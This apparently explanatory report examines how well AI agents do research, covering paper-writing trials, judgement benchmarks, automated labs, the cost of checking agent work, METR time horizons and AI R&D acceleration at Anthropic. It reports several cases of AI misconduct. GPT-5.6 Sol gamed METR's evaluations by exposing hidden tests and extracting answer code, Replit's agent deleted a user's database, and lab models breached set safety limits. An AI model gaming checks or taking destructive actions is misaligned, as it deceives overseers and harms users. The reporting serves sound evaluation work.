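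Two papers are still a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been hard on a different approach. Nobody gave a capable outside researcher the same six days and $3,000, so the grades show that the agents' papers were poor but not how much better a person would have done. In *TasteVal* (2026), a newer test of judgement about experiments, experts complete the tasks to provide a human baseline.

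The original researchers had far more time and computing power than the agents. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this mattered little, because the agents left resources unused and the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning. This argument is persuasive for the two Opus runs but less so for the GPT-5.6 Sol run, which ran out of money. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias.

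More capable models have come out since, and the project planned follow-up experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It could not use Fable 5 as a researcher in the first round because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. When asked to improve the scaffold after the pilot runs, Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the agents had done in their research. In Epoch AI's October test, the newer Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra began to struggle at the same stage as the CRUX agents, when they had to turn a promising direction into a workable experiment.

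### Why acceptance at a conference is weaker evidence

Papers by two earlier systems got through peer review, which seems to contradict these results. AI Scientist-v2, a successor to The AI Scientist, wrote three papers that its developers submitted to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Reviewers didn't know who had written them. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers then withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. Zochi, a system from Intology, had a paper accepted into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. People helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the reviewers.

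Acceptance is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than it may seem. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review.

With reviews this noisy, anyone who can produce papers cheaply can wait for a lucky acceptance. If a weak paper has a 10% chance, then the probability that at least one of 20 weak papers gets in is

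1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The developers of AI Scientist-v2 disclosed that they had submitted three papers, which makes their one success easier to interpret. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another study in which only 10 of 37 papers from autonomous systems passed an automated review, and human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

Blind review avoids the prejudice that a shadow evaluation can introduce. A better test might ask experts on a question to review several papers about it, some written by people and some by agents, without telling them which are which.

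### Choosing between proposals

The CRUX agents didn't have to choose a question, because the papers' authors had supplied it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests selection alone, by checking whether AI models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to research questions. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

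Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would choose it 77% of the time. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done barely better than chance. Almost all the other models were statistically close to chance.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general benchmarks for agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE. The test has too few pairs to show which model has the best judgement.

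Fable 5's accuracy seems to depend on the type of comparison. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it, even though a proposal that answers its question perfectly may not be worth six months of work.

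*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November measurements, which include tasks that depend on judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

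Both statements can be true if the bar is a minimum standard of quality. A design might be competent but measure something METR already knows, so nobody there would want to run it. The improvement over a year suggests that "useless" would be too harsh for the newest models. On another task, scoring philosophical arguments, models still did worse than people. By contrast, METR's time horizons have kept growing quickly on work that a program can check.

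### More rigorous but less novel

Agents may also choose from a smaller range of ideas than people do. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes a study of 900 agents in 35 simulated laboratories. Their research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts, and the agents still needed human guidance. Greater rigour can come with less novelty, because a safe extension of known work is easier to do carefully. A count of new concepts doesn't show how many were good.

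Other experiments suggest that agents' ideas are less varied as a group than people's, even when a single idea looks original. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an earlier test in which reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas but less feasible. When experts carried out the ideas, the model's advantage in novelty disappeared and reviewers rated the human projects higher. Another study they cite found that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people. A model's ideas could easily seem novel and still cover a narrow range if it proposed something surprising and then many small variations of it.

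In *IdeaTaste* (2026), agents read the literature of four areas of AI and computing research up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The agents fell well short of matching the human communities. They had less trouble finding the general directions than turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. The CRUX and Epoch AI results point to a similar weakness. However, the benchmark rewards agents for resembling a community, so it would penalize a brilliant proposal that no one else had thought of.

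In some respects, AI may have better judgement than people. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared the two on theories about academic discourse on gender and race inequality. The AI models were significantly more likely to revise their theories in light of new evidence, while the scientists updated their beliefs selectively. Evaluators also judged the AI theories to be better. However, the scientists' ideas were more diverse, and their combined forecasts were better for certain predictions. A laboratory that replaced ten researchers with ten copies of one model might therefore make some collective forecasts worse, even if the individual theories improved.

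Agents can already choose a question when the options are limited. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), several agents proposed research questions and another agent, acting as the principal investigator, evaluated them for novelty, logic, significance and feasibility. The agents then carried out a calibration study on real equipment. People had already built the apparatus and set its safety limits, which ruled out most possible questions, so the agents' choice was much easier than deciding which instrument to build.

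### Could many attempts replace good choices?

Experts often disagree, which is a reasonable argument against relying on human judgement. In *TASTE*, researchers' estimated agreement before discussion was only 53%. It rose to 68% after discussion for scores they felt strongly about, and reached 77% only when Baig and colleagues left out close calls. Some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If so, the test measures first impressions, and people and models might both do better with a week to investigate.

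If judgement is this unreliable, a laboratory might do better to try many ideas cheaply. Suppose that 5% of ideas are worth pursuing. Someone picking at random would need 20 attempts on average to find a good one. A judge who classifies 77% of good and bad ideas correctly would need about seven, and one who is right 60% of the time would need about 14. (The two accuracy figures come from TASTE, which tested choices between pairs, so these numbers are only illustrative.) Human selection would then cut the number of attempts to about a third. If agents cut the cost of each attempt to a tenth, choosing at random would cost less per good idea than human selection did at the original cost.

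This argument is strongest when a program can test for success. That was the case in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where starting from a researcher's idea gave the agents no advantage.

It is much weaker for questions like those in CRUX. Each Opus agent used little more than $1,000 of its model credits, so 20 attempts would cost perhaps $25,000 plus the rented chips. But someone would have to read all 20 papers closely enough to find the good one, which would take an expert 40 working days if each paper needs two. AI reviewers could do the first round of reading, and those in CRUX correctly rejected the agents' drafts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

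Similar agents may also have the same blind spots, as *Atria Dawn* points out. If all 20 agents start with similar hypotheses and give up on them after similarly weak tests, the 20 attempts are worth little more than one.

A person might therefore contribute most by stepping in briefly at the right moment. The AI reviews in CRUX had already identified many of the fatal faults, so a researcher who read the first reviews could have told the agent which objection mattered and sent it back to explore. This might have taken the researcher an hour. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test it because they wanted to know what the agents could do alone.

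*Atria Dawn* reports that its own team worked in roughly this way. In 769 task records from 56 participants, agents frequently proposed methods and made revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. Participants thought about a third of the completed tasks would have been infeasible without AI. The records show who made the decisions, but not whether the agents would have made worse ones.

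## Laboratory experiments

The CRUX agents ran hundreds of experiments in six days because every experiment was a computer program. A single experiment in a biology laboratory can take longer than that. Software can check a candidate answer in mathematics at almost no cost, but Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative.

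Physical results are also noisy. Two dishes of the same cells can respond differently to the same drug because one stood nearer the incubator door or received slightly more liquid. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly this many samples in each group:

n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

Here d is the true difference between treated and untreated samples, and s is the standard deviation among samples given the same treatment. If both are 20%, each group needs 16 dishes. If d is only 10% and s is still 20%, each group needs 64. Even 64 dishes can give a wrong result if they all contain growth medium from one bad batch, so careful laboratories repeat important experiments on different days with different materials.

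Mistakes are also more serious in a physical laboratory than in writing, where anyone can delete a false sentence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or put someone in danger.

### One round of research with Robin

In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that propose biological hypotheses: Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. Robin also analyses experimental results and uses them to suggest what to do next. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes how researchers used Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that can damage central vision.

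| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choose the disease | Researchers |
| Search the literature and propose helping cells behind the retina to clear more debris | Robin |
| Propose drugs and a first experiment | Robin |
| Carry out the experiment on cells | Researchers |
| Interpret the data and recommend a follow-up on cells treated with the compound Y-27632 | Robin |
| Treat the cells and sequence their RNA, which shows which genes are active | Researchers |
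| Find that ABCA1, a gene involved in moving fats out of cells, had become more active | Robin |
| Propose two more drugs, ripasudil and KL001 | Robin |
| Test the new drugs on human retinal cells | Researchers |

The researchers later found the same increase in ABCA1 in cells treated with ripasudil. That gave them a possible explanation for how the drug works, but not proof. Doctors already use ripasudil, while KL001 had never been used in people, according to FutureHouse (2025). Neither has yet been shown to help patients with this disease.

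Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* credits Robin with all the hypotheses, analyses and figures in the paper's main text. People chose the problem and did all the hands-on work with cells.

Robin's developers estimate that it cut the intellectual work of one round from between 872 and 937 human hours to less than two, Clinical Laboratory International reports. If the bench work took 300 hours, cutting the intellectual work from 900 hours to two would make that part 450 times faster, but the whole round only about four times faster, down from 1,200 hours to 302. A faster version of Robin could then save at most two more hours. A report from MIT and Google, covered by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技 in *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), likewise concludes that AI has made hypotheses easy to generate and experiments the new bottleneck.

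Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia, so it ran on models from 2025. Current models might propose better drugs, but someone would still have to test them.

Co-Scientist leaves more of the work to people, who set its objective and decide which of its proposals to test. In one study, researchers tested selected compounds on four lines of leukaemia cells, and one compound, KIRA6, was much more active against one line than against two of the others. Because people chose what to test, the results reflect their judgement as well as the quality of Co-Scientist's proposals. In a study of liver scarring, two of three recommended drugs that affect gene regulation worked in small laboratory-grown models of liver tissue, but three drugs are too few to show how often Co-Scientist's suggestions succeed.

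Co-Scientist's most striking result could be checked without waiting for a new experiment. Researchers at Imperial College London had spent years studying how bacteria of different species exchange DNA, but had not yet published their findings. Given only public information, Co-Scientist reached essentially the same explanation in about two days, according to 张 (2026) in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The researchers could recognise the right answer at once because they had already done the experiments. With a new question, they would have had to test the hypothesis after receiving it.

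### The column that Kosmos overlooked

People also correct AI analyses. A molecular geneticist at Stanford gave a dataset with 30 million rows to Kosmos, an AI system that analyses research data. 张 recounts that Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After the scientist pointed this out, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed.

Ignoring such a column can hide a real effect. If a signal rises by 20% in one kind of region and falls by 20% in the other, and the two kinds are equally common, the average change is zero. Repeating the analysis or adding more rows wouldn't reveal the effect.

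The scientist knew from working on the subject that this column mattered. If the file clearly described each column, Kosmos made a mistake that a better model might avoid. If the column had only an abbreviation as its heading and a code in each row, Kosmos lacked context, and even an excellent model might have needed someone to explain it.

### Interpreting raw results

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a benchmark of 100 routine tasks from wet labs, where people work with biological samples or chemicals. OpenAI built the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). An agent receives raw data such as microscope images, instrument readings, and photographs of bacterial colonies or of gels that separate DNA fragments into bands by size. It has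 to interpret the data, notice errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. Figures in published papers make an easier test because researchers usually leave out failed runs and ambiguous images.

GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points when it could use extra reasoning on each task, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautioned that a higher score doesn't mean a model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory.

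In one task, Astra counted the colonies on a plate, and its total was about 12% too high. It had missed some real colonies and counted empty spots as colonies. These mistakes partly cancel out, so the error in the total can be much smaller than the number of mistakes. On a plate with 100 colonies, for example, missing 10 and counting 22 empty spots would give the same 12% error. In another task, Astra correctly identified two band patterns but matched them to the wrong samples and chose the wrong colony. A laboratory that followed this advice might spend days growing the wrong bacteria.

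Agents have more trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and gave five agents only the evidence available at the time. It graded their answers against criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. None of the five met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

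One task involved four compounds that kill cells. One of them strongly activated a signalling pathway soon after treatment, but nobody had tested whether the activation killed the cells. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. When the researchers told Astra to rank first the experiment that could show whether a change causes an outcome or only accompanies it, its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

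Similar one-sentence hints corrected the main decision in all five tasks where Reilly and colleagues tried them. This suggests that the model had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. A person might therefore need to contribute only a little, although whoever wrote the hints already knew the answer, unlike a supervisor with a new problem. Gamow Labs, the company behind LabBench, offers to produce more such tasks for partners, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that agents need them.

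### Biomni's plan and the work at the bench

Biomni is a biomedical agent that began at Stanford and now belongs to the start-up Phylo. In a July 2026 test, researchers asked it to plan a gene-editing experiment that would insert a short piece of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that can carry genetic instructions into cells. Biomni worked out the sequence to insert, how to assemble the fragments, how to grow the bacteria and how to check whether the insertion had worked. Phylo's co-founder Yuanhao Qu described this as the entire process, according to 张.

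People still had to do all of the physical work, which meant mixing the DNA with the right enzymes, getting the plasmid into bacteria, growing them, picking colonies and testing them. They also had to deal with problems the plan didn't cover. If no colonies have grown by morning, the enzyme may have spoiled, the bacteria may have died before they received the plasmid, or the plate may contain too much antibiotic. An experienced biologist would have prepared a second plate with a plasmid known to work. If that plate is empty too, the new DNA probably isn't the problem.

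A plan can include that control, but it is hard to write down everything an experienced person knows, such as how firmly to mix fragile cells or when a liquid looks slightly wrong. The Cambridge computational biologist Ross King compares following an AI's plan to an inexperienced cook following a soufflé recipe. The soufflé can collapse even if the recipe includes every step.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined transcripts from a 2025 study in which beginners used language models for help with laboratory work. The models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill wasn't the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Older studies may therefore overstate how much laboratory work depends on skill that can't be written down. The improvement doesn't show that beginners can now do the work, because better instructions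 don't give them manual skill.

AI can also improve the procedure itself. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that changes proposed by GPT-5 made a procedure for copying DNA in bacteria 79 times more efficient. If a procedure yields 79 times as many correct copies, a beginner who loses nine out of ten still has nearly eight times as many as a skilled person got from the original procedure.

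### Laboratories that run themselves overnight

Robots can do the manual work of an experiment, at least for operations that someone has set them up to perform. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The A-Lab in Berkeley works this way on new materials. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots that mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the products with X-rays throughout the night. An AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next round.

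If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at the A-Lab, work stops and a graduate student receives an alert. The student can look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem remotely. Some of the equipment was not designed for robots, and early on the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people still set the direction and improve the machines.

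The A-Lab's speed didn't prevent a serious mistake in interpretation. In 2023, its team reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. The paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims. The robots had automated making the powders, but not establishing that nobody had made them before.

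A closed loop works well when the operations stay the same and each result is a number. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures, the machines tested them, and the results went back to the model. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of a given amount of protein by about 40% compared with the previous best, DeepTech深科技 reports.

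A harder test, AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), gave seven models control of real experiments at two automated laboratories. They ran 4,079 experiments, which averaged about 11 minutes of machine time each. Most were quick and cheap, such as mixing solutions to match a target colour. For most tasks, a model had only 12 rounds to find a good recipe. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard, and with eight ingredients none of 54 did. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in simulation but 16.46 with real equipment. Success in simulation is therefore poor evidence that an agent can manage a real laboratory.

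In some AISLE runs, the organisers secretly made the pipetting inaccurate partway through. The models got back to the target range in 12 of these 20 runs. Claude repeated an earlier recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that the system had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency but took it for noise. Gemini had the best score for optimisation but did not recover in any of its three runs.

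The models also had trouble staying within safety limits. In a simulated task, they were told in advance which results were forbidden, but no run reached the target without producing one. GLM wrongly predicted that a new recipe would stay within the limits, then made the same mistake in the next round. Software can easily refuse a command to heat a sample above a fixed temperature, but blocking a recipe is much harder when the danger depends on how the mixture behaves.

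People usually decide in advance what an AI agent may do in a laboratory. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent submit measurements, interpret them, flag failed experiments and rank oxidants (chemicals that take electrons from others) within limits set by people. They argue that a laboratory is autonomous only if its agent can act safely without supervision and hands decisions to a person when necessary. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) adds that even where robots run the experiments, a person typically judges whether a proposed design is feasible and likely to be informative.

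A language model isn't always the best replacement for a person. In *SlowLab*, Feng (2026) had three cheap models search for the best climate settings in a greenhouse over a simulated year. Their results were close to those of a grower's standard setting and clearly worse than those of Bayesian optimisation, an established statistical method that uses the results so far to select the next experiment. The models planted everything in two batches, so nothing they measured during a season affected what they planted. Stronger models might do better, but a laboratory may need neither a person nor a language model to adjust a few known settings.

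### LabOS and smart glasses

Few laboratories have robots for every operation, so another approach is to guide the person doing the work. LabOS, developed by Le Cong at Stanford, Mengdi Wang at Princeton and their colleagues, combines AI agents with smart glasses. The agents search the literature, criticise hypotheses and design experiments. A vision system monitors the bench through the glasses, guides the person and raises an alarm if the experiment departs from the plan, but the person stays in control. According to 张, the team has used LabOS to look for drug targets, identify genes involved in cell fusion and modify stem cells.

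An experiment with LabOS still needs as many people, but less experienced people might be able to do the work without an expert standing beside them. That depends on what the cameras can see. They could show someone reaching for the wrong tube, but a loose pipette tip is noticed by touch, and two clear liquids look the same. Recordings of skilled people at work might also capture some of the technique that written instructions leave out, and could later help train robots.

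### Which obstacles are physical

Better models alone would remove some of these limits and barely affect others.

| Case | Main limit | Effect of a better model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and Co-Scientist | Handling and equipment | Better proposals, but people still run the tests |
| Kosmos | Reasoning, or missing context | Removes the limit only if the files explain the column |
| Colony counts in BioBasicsBench | Perception | Could remove most of it |
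| First experiment in LabBench | Reasoning | Could remove most of it |
| Biomni | Handling | Clearer instructions, but the same bench work |
| Jams and spills in the A-Lab | Handling and equipment | Earlier diagnosis, but no way to reach the rack |
| Inaccurate pipetting in AISLE | Equipment, then reasoning | Faster recovery, but the pipette stays faulty |
| LabOS | Perception and handling | Better warnings, but a person still does the work |

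The rise from 43.8% to 66.7% on BioBasicsBench suggests that models' perception and reasoning are already improving quickly. Physical handling is improving separately and depends on robots as well as models. In another AISLE task, models had to dispense exact amounts of resin with automated equipment. Their combined success rate fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resin became thicker. Some failures came from poorly chosen settings, which a better model could correct, but thick resin also sticks to the equipment.

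A better model could reduce the number of experiments needed, though no model can make cells divide faster. If each experiment takes a week and they have to run one after another, an agent that finds a good drug in seven experiments instead of 20 saves 13 weeks without any new equipment.

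## When autonomy would be reliable enough

People can stop checking an agent's work, even if it still makes some mistakes, once failures are so rare that preventing them is no longer worth the time or money spent on checks. The success rate required depends on the task. It may be below 40% for a rough chart that somebody will glance at only once, and above 99.9% for a change to a hospital's dosing software.

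### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the agent's success rate, d the chance that a check catches a failure, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose that a check takes an engineer an hour, costs $100 and catches 80% of failures. If a failure that slips through costs $2,000, unchecked work makes sense once the agent succeeds more than about 94% of the time. If it costs $20,000, the threshold is about 99.4%. The general formula for the threshold is 1 − c ÷ (d × L), which gives these success rates:

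| Loss avoided | Check costs $100, catches 80% | Check costs $10, catches 80% | Check costs $100, catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 37.5% | 94% | Checking never pays |
| $2,000 | 94% | 99.4% | 87.5% |
| $20,000 | 99.4% | 99.94% | 98.8% |
| $200,000 | 99.94% | 99.994% | 99.9% |

A cheaper check raises the threshold, because a $10 check is worth buying even if the agent rarely fails. But the cheap check is often another AI, and using one lowers the threshold for the human check that follows. Suppose an AI reviewer has already caught 80% of the failures, and the engineer would catch 80% of the rest. For $2,000 failures, the engineer's check is now worth its cost only if the agent succeeds less than 69% of the time, instead of 94%. For $20,000 failures, the threshold falls from 99.4% to 96.9%. Both thresholds fall further if the engineer tends to miss the same failures as the AI.

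A laboratory rarely knows p or d, but it doesn't need to know them separately. It can count the share of checks that find a failure, which equals (1 − p) × d. If each check costs $100, checking saves money when more than one check in 20 finds a $2,000 failure, or more than one in 200 finds a $20,000 failure.

To be 95% confident that fewer than one check in 20 would find a failure, the laboratory needs about 60 checks in a row that find nothing. For one in 200, it needs about 600, which would cost $60,000. The count should start again with a new model or a new kind of task, because the failure rate may be different. New models arrive every few months, so a laboratory with expensive failures and few tasks may never complete enough checks.

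### Failures that nobody notices

A check that misses most failures is seldom worth its cost, even when the work is too unreliable to trust. Suppose an agent gets half of its analyses wrong, and its mistakes look so plausible that a reviewer catches only one in ten. If each failure costs $2,000, a $100 check prevents an average loss of $100, so the laboratory loses an average of $1,000 per analysis whether it checks or not. Unless a correct analysis is worth more than $2,000, the laboratory should find a better check or stop using the agent.

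Counting the failures found is misleading in this case. One check in 20 finds a failure, so the agent appears to be right 95% of the time. Planting known errors in some of the work, as in the tests of human review, would reveal that the reviewer misses nine out of ten errors.

Automatic scoring can miss failures too. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Someone who saw only the scores would have accepted a time horizon of more than 270 hours instead of about 11. METR thinks a scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate could differ in another laboratory.

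### Harm that can't be undone

When a mistake is reversible, the loss is mostly the work of repairing it. Lemkin recovered the database that Replit's agent had deleted, so a check after the deletion still helped him. If the database had been unrecoverable, only a check before the deletion could have prevented the loss.

The formula also uses averages, which are a poor guide when a single failure would be disastrous. An agent that succeeds 99.4% of the time has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 100 tasks. A company can budget for an occasional $20,000 failure, but not for one that would bankrupt it. Copies of the same model may also fail together. A thousand mistakes made at once cost as much on average as a thousand spread over ten years, but they are much harder to recover from.

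Limiting the damage an agent can do is often easier than making it more reliable. An agent that can write only to a copy of a database can't destroy the original, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. A person can then approve the few irreversible steps, such as switching to the new database, emailing customers or using up the last of a tissue sample. If only three of a project's 200 steps are irreversible, this takes little of the person's time. But someone has to recognise those three steps in advance, which can be difficult, as it was with AISLE's recipes, where the danger depended on how a mixture behaved.

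### How fast time horizons are growing

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so the more reliable it has to be, the shorter the tasks people can leave it to do alone. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, an agent that succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks will succeed on 94% of 90-minute tasks and 99.4% of tasks that take about nine minutes. If failures become ten times as expensive, the longest task people can leave unchecked becomes about ten times shorter.

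Growing time horizons could make up for that quickly. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, a year of progress would offset a tenfold increase in the cost of failure. The long-run doubling time in METR's original paper was longer, at six or seven months. The November update also added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reports. METR had regarded estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because its earlier set had too few long tasks.

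Even people close to the measurements have underestimated the trend. In January, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's estimate was very imprecise, however, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

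The year of progress would make up for more harmful failures only if horizons at very high reliability grow as fast as the published ones. METR expects them to, because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. Nobody has measured the trend at 99%. One of the main researchers behind the time horizon wrote in a note for METR that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of those tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

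The same note warns against reading a time horizon as a limit on what people can delegate. Some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the human work, because an agent that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways. If ten five-minute interventions become five 12-minute ones, the total time a person spends on them rises from 50 minutes to 60.

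Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Very long horizons may not have a clear meaning, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human work that lasts for months involves other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who gets none, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two.

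### What the statistical critiques change

Two recent reanalyses question the exact horizons but not the overall trend. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian fitted METR's results for 26 AI models with a more flexible curve, which predicted results excluded from the fit better than METR's method did. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but because two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, they think the step from a four-minute horizon to a 15-minute one may have been quite small.

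The best models' 50% horizons passed that easy stretch some time ago, but their 80% horizons passed it more recently, since GPT-5's 80% horizon was still about 25 minutes in 2025. Some of the recent growth in 80% horizons may therefore have been easy to achieve, and further growth should be harder.

Another weakness is that METR treats each task's human completion time as if it were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in those times to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks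 to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

A factor of 2.3 matters little to a forecaster, since it shifts a date by only about four months at the current rate. But someone deciding whether to check an agent's work today needs to know whether the horizon is 40 minutes or an hour and a half.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The trend could speed up if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data and staff for the assessment. The plausible range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz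 (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative because that evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

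Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have shown whether people's decisions were slowing the research down, and if so, which ones. Without it, readers can learn from the public report that AI is speeding up Anthropic's work, but not much about where people are still needed in it.

The main public evidence of acceleration is a chart of Anthropic's models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including unreleased models that make the acceleration clearer. But the chart has so few models that it allows more than one interpretation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, dprkay (2026) suggests that capabilities made one large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, then improved 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump with no acceleration, but a combination of the two fits the data quite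 well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump from a larger kind of model might not happen again.

Faster progress on the index also may not extend to work that is hard to score. Epoch AI separately found an acceleration on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers have trained models heavily in these areas because a program can easily verify the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

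If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have accelerated the researchers' own work by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough calculation. (Cotra did not work on the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.) Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, so that output is proportional to √(labour × computing power), then two to three times the output from the same computing power requires

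2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times the labour

Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12. Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and computing power. If labour accounted for 70% of the output instead of half, improving methods 2.5 times as fast would take about 3.7 times the labour, compared with Cotra's 6.3.

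A project could speed up tenfold and still need the researcher. If it used to take ten days of someone's time and now takes one, that day may consist mainly of the decisions that agents still make badly.

### How close Mythos 5.2 comes to full automation

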